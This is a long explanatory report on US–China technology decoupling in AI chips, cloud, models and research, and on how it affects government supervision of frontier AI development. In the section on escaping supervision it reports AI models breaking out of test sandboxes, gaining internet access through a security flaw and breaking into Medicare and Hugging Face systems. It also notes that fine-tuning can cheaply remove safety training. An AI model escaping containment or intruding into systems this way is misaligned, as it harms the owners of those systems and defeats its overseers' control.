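# Technology decoupling and the supervision of frontier AI

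## How frontier AI is built and where governments can intervene

Technology decoupling is the deliberate reduction of technological dependence between countries, either by denying supply to a rival or by refusing to rely on it. In artificial intelligence (AI), the term mostly refers to the United States and China, which are separating the chips, data centres and models their AI industries run on. Other countries face pressure to choose American or Chinese technology or build their own. Decoupling can affect supervision, meaning a public authority's ability to know about AI development, apply rules to it and enforce them. Much of the concern is about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Whether decoupling puts some frontier development beyond effective supervision depends a good deal on how companies build these models and which suppliers they need.

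### From chip design to data centre

A frontier model needs thousands of specialised chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform many multiplications in parallel. Nvidia, a Californian company, dominates the design of these chips. Its chip revenue reached $125.7 billion in 2025, almost 74% more than second-placed Samsung's, according to heise's *Chip market grew by over 20 percent in 2025*. AMD sells competing chips, and Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres. All four companies outsource manufacturing.

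The manufacturer is usually TSMC, in Taiwan. Its factories print circuits onto silicon discs called wafers, which it then cuts into individual chips, or dies. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry, estimates that TSMC fabricates about 90% of the world's most advanced chips. To draw the finest patterns, TSMC needs lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that the technology took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Money alone would not be enough for a newcomer to replicate it.

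The die that does the arithmetic (the logic die) sits idle when it has to wait for data. AI chips therefore carry high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed right beside the logic die to supply it with data quickly. Three companies make it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Memory has become the most expensive part of the chip, at about two-thirds of component cost by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). The memory makers also depend on ASML. *SK Hynix invests in EUV as AI boom tightens conventional DRAM supply* (Garg, 2026) reports that the company plans to buy around $8 billion of EUV equipment by the end of 2027.

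In the last step, packaging, TSMC mounts the logic die and the memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. TSMC fabricates the logic die roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages it roughly 8 weeks before.

These stages are scarce in different ways. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four big American designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory but only about 12% of its advanced logic. Phones and laptops also use advanced logic, whereas there is little demand for the other two outside AI. Epoch AI infers these percentages from company revenue and estimated prices, so they are imprecise, but the gap is far too wide for that to change the conclusion. A country that wants to make its own AI chips therefore needs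 memory and packaging as well as a good logic factory, and for most of 2025 memory and packaging were harder to get.

Finished chips go into servers, which are housed in data centres with heavy power supplies and cooling. An Nvidia system with eight H100s, the company's standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, draws 10.2 kilowatts, according to the figures Sastry and colleagues use. At that rate, 10,000 H100s need nearly 13 megawatts, excluding cooling and networking. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses a rounder figure of 10 megawatts. Many AI developers don't own data centres but rent time on the chips from cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The owner of the chips, the country hosting the building and the company training the model can therefore be three different parties.

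### Training a model and running it

Training uses chips and data to produce a model. The developer starts with a network of parameters, adjustable numbers that determine what the network produces, and feeds it text in small pieces called tokens. The network predicts the next token, and the software measures the error and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. A large run repeats this over trillions of tokens. Thousands of chips divide the work, but they all correct the same set of parameters, so they have to merge their corrections before the next step begins. Developers therefore put the chips close together, with very fast links between them. Further rounds of training then make the raw model useful, for instance as an assistant that follows instructions.

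Running the finished model is called inference. The parameters no longer change, and separate copies don't need to communicate with each other, so a developer can spread them across many buildings. One copy of a frontier model needs perhaps only a few dozen chips, according to Sastry and colleagues. Serving millions of users takes many copies, and inference in total uses more of the world's AI computing power than training does. The company estimates they cite for inference's share range from 60% at Google to 90% at Amazon's cloud business, and all predate ChatGPT.

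The line between training a model and running it has blurred. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, notes that newer models gain ability by computing for longer before they answer, and that some training methods now consist largely of the model generating attempts and learning from them. Both changes weaken the old rule of thumb that the size of the main training run predicts how capable a model will be. Erben, Negele and colleagues still consider the size of that run the best measure available before a model's release.

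Finally, the developer decides whether and how to release the model. It can keep the parameters on its own servers and sell access, or it can publish them as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. It can also keep the model for internal use.

### Counting compute

Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI. Its basic unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. An H100 chip peaks at close to 10^15 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, a common format for training.

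Data centres contain many kinds of chip, so analysts often measure their computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same compute. A chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two H100-equivalents.

US export rules use a different measure, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it is processing. For the H100, that is about 990 × 16, or roughly 15,800. At 8 bits, the chip runs twice as fast on numbers half as long, so its TPP stays the same and a seller gains nothing by quoting the higher speed. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, rewrote the control list entry that relies on TPP. TPP does not account for memory. The bureau's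 *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which opened the way for some sales to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000, adds a separate limit on how fast a chip's memory can deliver data.

The compute in a training run follows from four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20% to 60% for language models, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data to arrive or for an earlier calculation to finish. They estimate that a modern training run lasts two to four months.

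A cluster of 10,000 H100s has a peak speed of 10^19 FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation it achieves 4 × 10^18, so over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, it performs about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. A few dozen chips can run a frontier model, but nobody trains one on so few because 36 H100s would need 68 years to do the same job.

A second way to estimate total training compute requires no knowledge of the hardware. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out the corrections takes about four more, so training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, only the active ones count. This method gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Meta's Llama 3.1, a 2024 model with 405 billion parameters. Meta trained it on 16,384 H100s, which would need about 67 days at 40% utilisation, well within the usual range. Erben and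 colleagues recommend that regulators compare the two estimates, because a developer that misstates one would have to falsify the other to match. During inference, producing a token takes only the first two operations per parameter, so Llama's training run used as much compute as producing about 47 trillion tokens of output.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. That number is still in the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, current to July 2026. The 90-day run on 10,000 chips would pass the threshold after about 29 days and finish at three times that level. It would still not be a frontier run. By July 2024, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had 100,000 H100s in a single cluster, enough for ten times as much compute in the same period. *AI model providers' outdated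 regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) describes the EU figure as a relic of 2023 that tens of models were about to pass. The threshold also looks low given how much hardware exists. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, about 2,000 times as many as the run would use.

### Where governments can intervene

The process offers a government four main places to act.

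- It can block or license the sale of chips and of the machines that make them; the Bureau of Industry and Security, for example, now reviews applications to sell Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, and caps shipments of such a chip at half the volume sold for use in the United States.
- It can make data centres report what they have and check who is renting it, and the same US rule requires Chinese buyers to screen customers who would use the chips over a network.
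- It can regulate the developers themselves, as the European Commission has been able to do since 2 August 2026 with powers to investigate, order corrections and impose fines, which Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, describes.
- It can restrict the sale or use of released models, or hold companies liable for the harm they do.

The last of these is weak on its own. Stolen or published parameters can run on so few chips that finding every copy is nearly impossible, and people who obtain them can remove the model's safeguards. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who stripped the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 with $200 and one GPU. They conclude that governments must also regulate development, and that controlling compute is the most practical way to do so. Chips are physical objects that a regulator can count and a supplier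 can withhold, and few companies make them.

The same authors are candid about what could undo this. Cutting a country off from chips gives it a stronger reason to build a supply chain of its own. They expect that to be extremely difficult, but if it succeeded it would reduce the ability to govern AI through compute, including for purposes that have nothing to do with the original quarrel. Their worry covers the first steps of a longer argument. To get from there to the claim that decoupling lets AI development escape supervision, one also has to assume something about the regulators on the other side, who may have perfectly good authority over their own companies, and something about how good the resulting models would be. In full, the argument has five premises:

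1. The supervision of frontier AI relies on a shared supply chain.
2. Decoupling creates development pipelines that do not need that supply chain. (A development pipeline is the chips, data centres, staff, data and training runs through which one developer produces a model.)
3. Outsiders cannot see what happens in those pipelines or constrain it.
4. The authorities at home will not supervise them well enough.
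5. The pipelines are capable enough for their products to matter.

If all five are true, decoupling leaves some important AI development outside effective supervision.

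## What decoupling means and how far it has gone

The second premise is true only if a developer on one side can now do without suppliers on the other. Whether that is so depends partly on what counts as decoupling, because people also use the word for policies that cut far fewer ties between the two sides.

A government that de-risks reduces its dependence only where losing a supplier or strengthening a rival would be dangerous. For advanced chips, this can have the same effect as decoupling, and the two policies differ in how much other trade they restrict. A government that diversifies adds suppliers without dropping any. Localisation brings production, data or computing inside a country's borders, whoever designed or owns it. *Digital Disintegration* (Weymouth, 2025) gives the example of a German system for public services that uses technology from the American company OpenAI but runs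 in the cloud of SAP, a German software company.

Decoupling needs a cut, and either the supplier or the buyer can make it.

### Denial and refusal

In autumn 2026, about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips sat in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. On the mainland, sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight of them, around three times the price a year earlier. Stock was available and Chinese companies plainly wanted it, so the barrier was their own government's refusal. That refusal will probably last only as long as Beijing thinks the benefit to Chinese chipmakers outweighs the harm to Chinese AI developers.

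The United States and China each restrict some exports to the other and turn away some of the other's products. The University System of Georgia, for example, put the Chinese model DeepSeek on its list of prohibited applications soon after the model's release, according to a guest post for the Internet Governance Project, an American research group. Weymouth notes that China's export restrictions have concentrated on strategic raw materials.

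### American controls since 2022

In October 2022 the Biden administration barred exports to China of Nvidia's best AI chips, then the A100 and H100, along with advanced chipmaking equipment. Nvidia responded with less capable versions, the A800 and H800, and in October 2023 new rules extended the ban to those too. DeepSeek still built V3 and R1, the models that made it famous, on H800s, as Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) point out in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*.

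The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 went much further. It required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers by how closely they aligned with American security interests. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it, and did not enforce the rule. The text stayed in the regulations until November 2026, when a rule on remote access to chips formally removed it, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

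By then policy towards China had partly reversed. In December 2025 President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200 if the US government received 25% of the revenue. Under a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026, officials review licence applications case by case instead of refusing them by default. The law firm Baker McKenzie lists several conditions besides the performance limits and the volume cap. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before they leave, the exporter must certify that Chinese orders will not delay American ones, and the application must list remote users from China, Russia and several other countries. The chips come from Taiwan and have to enter the United States on their way to China, so the government collects its share as a 25% import duty.

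The House Foreign Affairs Committee later published the licensing figures. Between December 2025 and May 2026, chip companies applied to sell 3.4 million chips to China and the Bureau of Industry and Security approved 879,868, about a quarter, as Mathur reports in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*. The chips were Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* lists 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. Together these companies account for 31% of the approved chips, and all four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies.

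An H200 calculates as fast as an H100 and has more memory, so the approved chips would supply at least as much compute as 87 clusters of 10,000 H100s. But the orders Mathur describes were still listed as "not shipped", and a Commerce Department official told the committee in July that deliveries had begun but were very small. Washington also did not approve Nvidia's most advanced chips. The H200 is two generations behind the current Rubin chips, and The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that the administration never agreed to sales of Blackwell, the generation in between.

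### Beijing's restrictions

China has its own licensing system, which nearly mirrors the American one. James (2026) explains in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, has to approve each purchase of H200s, and that state-funded data centres may not use foreign AI chips at all. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, although the United States had cleared Chinese customers for up to 100,000 each. Goel writes in *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments* that Beijing wants companies to keep most of the rest outside the mainland. Companies can use them in Hong Kong, which has a separate customs border but little spare power or data-centre space.

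Beijing seems to want Chinese developers to train models that can compete with American ones without Chinese chipmakers losing customers. In July officials reportedly told companies that import approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, for training, and that companies should favour Chinese chips for inference. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) describes the imports as temporary relief for a training bottleneck, with self-sufficiency still the goal. According to Goel, most Chinese AI companies train on Nvidia chips even when they run the finished models on Chinese ones.

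Not all of this is due to American controls. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* observes that Chinese policy already seeks self-reliance and restricts foreign companies' access to the market as Chinese companies become able to compete. Jin and colleagues find self-reliance among the national priorities in China's 13th Five-Year Plan, which began in 2016. The controls did not create this goal, though they may have made it more urgent.

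Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026. On 17 November it told investors that it had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia gave no reason. Beijing was holding chips back while Washington tightened its rules, so it is hard to say which government ended the trade. Chinese companies would still depend on Nvidia without the H200. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker product that US rules permit, for over $35 billion at list price.

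### Equipment, cloud, models and standards

Decoupling in chipmaking equipment is sharp for the most advanced tools, and almost all of it comes from the supplier side. The Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make many of these tools, coordinated their restrictions with the United States, and ASML's EUV machines do not go to China. Chinese factories already have older foreign machines, which export rules cannot remove.

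Cloud computing is less separated than chip sales, because Chinese companies can use chips abroad that they could not import. Nvidia and the US government have both begun to restrict this. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Nvidia told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. The November 2026 rule requires licences for chips bound for data centres that sell large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. Chinese cloud companies have also expanded abroad, and Weymouth cites a count of 97 Chinese cloud zones in 37 partner countries.

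Open-weight models spread easily between the US and China. Jin and colleagues tracked their use in software projects, research papers and patents. Developers in each country adopted the other's models, and American and Chinese researchers engaged with Chinese models at broadly similar rates. The exception was US patents, which often mentioned Llama, ChatGPT and Claude but almost never Qwen or DeepSeek. Jin and colleagues suspect legal caution is the reason, because American companies do refer to Chinese models in their research papers. Commercial use of Chinese models is therefore probably higher than the patents suggest.

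Their data also suggest that denying chips may have encouraged developers to share models. Around major US policy events, the number of weekly forks (copies that developers make of a project to work on it themselves) rose by 0.143 per repository for Chinese language-model projects and by 0.012 for American ones. This does not show that the policies caused the increase, because Chinese companies were also releasing far more open models in those years. But it is consistent with developers valuing open-weight models more when they are unsure of their chip supply.

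There is less evidence of decoupling in standards. The most important technical standard is CUDA, Nvidia's proprietary programming interface, which most AI developers use to write their software. It is one reason Chinese companies still want Nvidia chips, and every project they move to domestic hardware weakens CUDA's position as a standard. The Internet Governance Project post argues that AI is unlikely to split into incompatible systems, because language models are applications and do not need the universal compatibility that operating systems and networks do. The institutions that write rules are more divided. China does not belong to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that does much of the work on AI standards, and is setting up its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

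### What patents and papers measure

Researchers are the remaining layer, and the only one with good long-run figures. The Internet Governance Project post splits decoupling into declining collaboration, declining dependence and diverging technical paths. Co-authorship measures collaboration and citations come closer to measuring dependence, and either can change without the other.

Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Patents in the United States and China*, trained a language model to recognise AI patents and found 876,668 American ones granted from 1976 to 2023 and 651,630 Chinese ones from 2010 to 2023. They then measured how readily inventors in each country cite the other's patents. For Chinese patents citing American ones, the index is

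p = (citations to US patents ÷ number of US patents) ÷ (citations to Chinese patents ÷ number of Chinese patents)

where the patent counts cover everything already granted and so available to cite. Suppose Chinese AI patents make 300 citations to a stock of 6 million US patents and 200 to a stock of 4 million Chinese ones. Both rates are 50 per million, so p equals 1 and Chinese inventors show no preference. A value above 1 means that they lean towards American work. A second index swaps the countries.

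Both indices rose fairly steadily after 2005, and Fang and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence of decoupling in AI. They also find that Chinese AI patents cite American work more intensively than other Chinese patents do, while American AI patents cite Chinese work less intensively than other American patents do. Han and colleagues, who devised the index, found in 2024 that links across all technologies grew in the early 2000s but have weakened in recent years, so AI may be an exception.

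The Chinese half of this result needs some caution. If China's stock in the example doubles to 8 million while the citations stay the same, p rises to 2, even though nobody has learned more from the United States. China's patent stock did grow very fast, and critics argue that subsidies filled it with patents of little value. The American half is more convincing, because the index rose even though a growing Chinese stock pushes it down.

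Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, analysed scientific papers and reached the opposite conclusion. They counted how often each pair of countries wrote papers together or cited each other in nearly 2 million AI papers published between 1990 and 2021. Raw counts favour countries that publish a lot. In 2021, France wrote 198 papers with Italy and only 52 with Tunisia, but France accounted for 5% of Italy's collaborations and almost 15% of Tunisia's. The study therefore compared each count with randomised networks that kept every country's overall activity about the same, and treated a tie as significant if it was more than two standard deviations stronger than expected by chance.

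On that test, the United States had significant ties with 46 countries in 2017–2021 and China with 17, but they had none with each other. US–China collaboration and citation grew in absolute terms from 2000 to 2021 but fell further behind what the two countries' output would predict. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) links a fall in the international share of machine-learning papers between 2020 and 2024 to less work between China and the United States. *Evolving landscape of US-China science collaboration* (2023) cites a count showing that, across all sciences, the number of authors with affiliations in both countries fell by more than 20% after 2019.

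The studies disagree largely because they use different comparisons. Fang and colleagues compare cross-border citations with domestic ones, whereas Gallo and colleagues compare the US–China tie with the two countries' ties to everyone else. American and Chinese researchers can draw more on each other's work than they used to while their tie weakens relative to their ties with other partners. Neither study is much evidence about the effects of the chip controls. The divergence in papers began some twenty years before the controls, and both datasets stop before the dispute over the H200. Both studies also measure learning from published work, which a chip licence does not restrict.

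### Techno-blocs

If the United States and China are separating, other countries have to decide whom to work with. Weymouth, writing in the journal *International Organization*, argues that they are forming "techno-blocs", coalitions of governments and companies that coordinate control over the main ingredients of AI and exclude outsiders. In this account, companies such as Nvidia and TSMC are powerful, and world trade rules are designed to constrain states rather than companies. Governments therefore bargain with these companies, offering energy, capital or market access in return for chips and computing. A country may belong to more than one bloc, such as one for computing and another for regulation.

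The theory works well as a description, but as an explanation it gives companies too much weight, at least for chips. Washington aimed the October 2022 controls at a rival state. Nvidia's chief executive lobbied for months for permission to sell the H200 in China and got it, but Washington held back Blackwell, and Beijing then left most of the H200s in Hong Kong. Nvidia's 51% rule for cloud providers fits the theory better, because under it a private company polices the boundary of a bloc.

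The Gulf states have struck the clearest bargain. The United Arab Emirates adopted American security standards and offered finance and cheap energy in return for Nvidia chips and a large data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. In November 2025 Washington approved chips worth an estimated $1 billion for the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, according to a congressman's letter quoted in Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China's military edge*. Yet an Emirati fund, MGX, is also helping to pay for data centres in France, which promotes itself as an alternative to both American and Chinese AI.

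Europe has few leading AI companies and relies on the size of its market for influence. The AI Act applies to any company that offers AI systems to users in the EU, wherever it is based. In research, European countries are moving in different directions. Gallo and colleagues find that Germany and the United Kingdom are moving closer to the United States and away from China; that France, Italy and the Netherlands are moving closer to both; and that Poland is moving closer to China and away from the United States.

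India is harder to assign to either the American or the Chinese side. Its research ties with the United States weakened greatly between 2000 and 2017–2021, though they were still significant, while its ties with China strengthened. Gallo and colleagues suggest that India may be becoming a pole of its own. Washington does not treat it as a risk on the scale of the Gulf. The licence requirements of November 2026 name the Emirates and five other countries, but not India.

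A country's position can also differ between layers. South Korea and Taiwan make the memory and the logic dies for America's AI chips, but both moved towards China and away from the United States in AI research.

### Cases that test the definition

Suppose Tencent trains a model on H200 chips whose sale both governments have approved. The purchase keeps Tencent dependent on an American supplier, but it is consistent with decoupling because both governments limit such sales and treat them as exceptions, and Beijing intends the dependence to shrink. Decoupling describes the direction of policy, while the second premise is about the current situation, in which Tencent still needs the shared supply chain to train its models.

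A Chinese chip factory that runs Dutch lithography machines and relies on their manufacturer, ASML, for parts and repairs is harder to classify. A developer that buys the factory's chips needs no American chip licence and has decoupled from Nvidia, but it still depends indirectly on ASML. If the Dutch government stopped the servicing, the factory's output would fall as the machines wore out, so the effect would be much slower than that of a ban on finished chips.

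A European state that rents American cloud services and also runs Chinese open-weight models has diversified. It would be decoupling only if it gave one of them up. It may not have a free choice, because the November 2026 licence requirement for data centres with large Chinese customers applies worldwide. A European cloud company could put its supply of American chips at risk by selling to both sides.

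The separation is therefore nearly complete for EUV machines and for legal sales of Nvidia's newest chips, but slight for open-weight models. A developer's independence is limited by the input that is hardest to replace, which for most Chinese developers in 2026 is still the chips they train on.

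## What it means for AI development to escape supervision

A developer that needed no foreign suppliers would still be subject to its own government. Tencent, for example, has to obey Chinese regulators whether or not it trains on Nvidia chips. Leaving the shared supply chain is therefore different from escaping supervision, and whether it leads to escape depends on what supervision consists of.

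### Jurisdiction, visibility and leverage

Supervision has three parts: jurisdiction, which is legal authority over a developer; visibility, which is knowledge of what the developer does; and leverage, which is the means to make the developer change what it does. An authority can lose one of these and keep the others.

In 2026, Australia had jurisdiction over a break-in by AI systems but lacked visibility into it. On 18 June, during a test, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) broke into Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. Australian law covers break-ins to Australian government computers. But OpenAI told the government only 84 days after the break-in, in a letter to a shared email address, according to Jauns.lv's *Kurš kuru kontrolē*. The company had known since August.

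Britain was in nearly the opposite position with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that in August the model bypassed the UK AI Security Institute's sandbox, a sealed test environment. British officials learned something important about the model, but they have no authority over how Moonshot trains its next one.

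The United States cannot regulate Tencent's training runs, but it can stop Tencent from buying American chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an international system based on this kind of leverage, in which countries could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified how they regulate frontier developers. The threat of losing American chips would not work on a Chinese developer that no longer wanted them. Beijing would keep its authority over that developer and might well gain leverage, since more of the developer's suppliers would be Chinese.

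"Outside supervision" always means outside a particular authority's supervision. Decoupling most clearly weakens American and European supervision of Chinese developers, though others may still supervise them.

### Four ways to be outside

AI development can be beyond an authority's supervision for four reasons, which call for different remedies:

- No rule covered the activity in the first place. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, gives the example of people who remove a model's safeguards by training it a little further. Researchers have done this with ten examples for less than $0.20, which is far too little computing for EU guidelines to treat them as the provider of a new model. The remedy is a better rule.
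- The activity moved somewhere laxer because an authority restricted the supervised channel. This is displacement, and Gomes expects it wherever governments restrict access to AI without offering a supervised alternative. The remedy is to extend supervision to the new place or to make the old channel usable again.
- The developer concealed the activity, for example by training on smuggled chips. A rule applies, but the authority does not know that anyone has broken it. It needs better ways of finding out, such as inspections or protection for whistleblowers.
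- A foreign authority supervises the activity, but outsiders cannot check how well. More rules at home do not help with this. Outsiders need verification, meaning methods by which one party can check another's claims about its AI development.

Decoupling most directly affects foreign supervision that outsiders cannot check, because it cuts the business ties through which they could learn about a developer and put pressure on it. It can also cause displacement. Gaps in the rules and concealment exist with or without decoupling, though a separate supply chain may make it easier to hide things from foreigners.

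News reports in 2026 often used "escape" in a different sense, to mean an AI system breaking out of a test environment. *Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?* (Zhong Yan, 2026) describes a case from July, when OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI had loosened the models' safety restrictions but denied them direct internet access. The models exploited a security flaw to get online, inferred that the model-sharing platform Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and broke into it.

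OpenAI lost control of its software but remained under the jurisdiction of the same authorities. A developer could also hide from every regulator while keeping its models safely contained. But a breakout can reveal what a company has been doing in private. In this case, OpenAI had not yet released one of the two models, which was more capable than its flagship.

### What Brussels, Beijing and Washington can do

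Belfield sorts the duties of frontier developers into four groups: notifying the government before a frontier training run, describing their physical security and cybersecurity, reporting large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs, and sharing the results of safety tests. In September 2024 Belfield described all four as existing American requirements. They came from an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The list is still a useful standard for supervision because it covers development as well as release.

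The European Union's AI Act now comes closest to it in law. Foreign companies that place a general-purpose model on the EU market generally have to appoint a representative there. Any developer on that market must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, the 10^25 FLOP threshold. It also has to evaluate the model, protect it from theft, report serious incidents and address systemic risks. These risks include AI acting outside human control, as The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* notes. The Act has no equivalent of Belfield's data-centre reports.

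Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of annual sales. But it can only put pressure on companies that want European customers, and it relies largely on what they hand over to know what they are doing.

Chiueh points out in *Why Should Governments Regulate AI?* that developers in China must register their large language models with the government and pass tests before release. Since September 2025, Chinese rules have also required labels on AI-generated content. The main registration rules date from 2023 and exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a model can be quite advanced before its developer has to register it.

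Newer rules are moving closer to regulating development itself. In May 2026 three Chinese agencies issued a policy on AI agents that names "operational loss of control" as a security risk and requires developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* describes a tiered system in which sectors such as healthcare and public safety face mandatory standards, government filing and product recalls, while low-risk sectors regulate themselves. Officials have also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, according to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*.

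On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a senior official at the National Development and Reform Commission, announced plans for safety standards covering AI from development to operation. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn* reports that developers would have to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, with transition periods to ease the burden. If the planned standards cover training runs and internal tests, they could close the gap in the 2023 rules.

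The United States has few binding federal rules on frontier development, though the government does test models. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had done about 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, according to Jurnalul's *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech*. Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to testing, and OpenAI had given the government GPT-5.5 before its launch. In June President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary federal vetting of the most advanced models for up to a month before release.

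Ten days after that order, the government directed Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline for everyone. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. In a statement quoted in Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*, Anthropic complained that the directive did not specify the security concern. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls by 1 July, again without an explanation. The episode showed how much leverage the government has when it chooses to use it, but export controls are an awkward tool for supervising how a company trains and tests a model because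 they determine only who may use it.

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord that covers development as well as deployment. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the companies' promises to monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour "during training and deployment", to work with an independent external auditor, and to have a board committee receive the auditor's reports. The accord is voluntary, though the president called it "morally binding" (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026). The audit reports go to the company's own board, so public authorities see them only if the company chooses to share them.

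State law does more. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on large companies that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP. They must publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and regularly send it summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, far lower than the EU's. New York has passed a similar law.

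### Would a separate bloc supervise its own developers badly?

People who expect the authorities at home to supervise their own developers badly usually have China in mind.

Chinese officials have at least identified the danger. A safety framework issued in September 2024 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China said that future AI might acquire resources, replicate itself and compete with humans for control. The expanded version of September 2025 added "preventing loss of control" to its governing principles. In July 2026 President Xi said that AI should always remain under human control.

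Qing Yuan (2026) goes further in *How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*, an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*. Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints, and warns that AI could develop unintended goals and even threaten human survival in an "intelligence explosion", usually understood as a period when AI rapidly improves itself. The essay also blames unilateral export controls for splitting the AI supply chain and eroding the trust that countries need for joint risk assessments.

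According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The post also cautions that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that it does not call for slowing down. The essay is good evidence that senior people in Beijing may discuss loss of control openly, but poor evidence of what regulators check when a company brings them a model.

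Much of what they check is content, meaning what a model says to the public. Safety testing concerns what a model can do, such as finding software vulnerabilities or evading its operators. *China's Draft Regulations On Human-Like AI* (Picozza, 2026) summarises draft rules from December 2025 that require all output from human-like AI services to conform to "core socialist values". Providers must file a security assessment with provincial regulators when, among other things, they launch a service or reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. These user thresholds measure audience size, so a more dangerous model used only by 50 engineers inside a company would never reach them.

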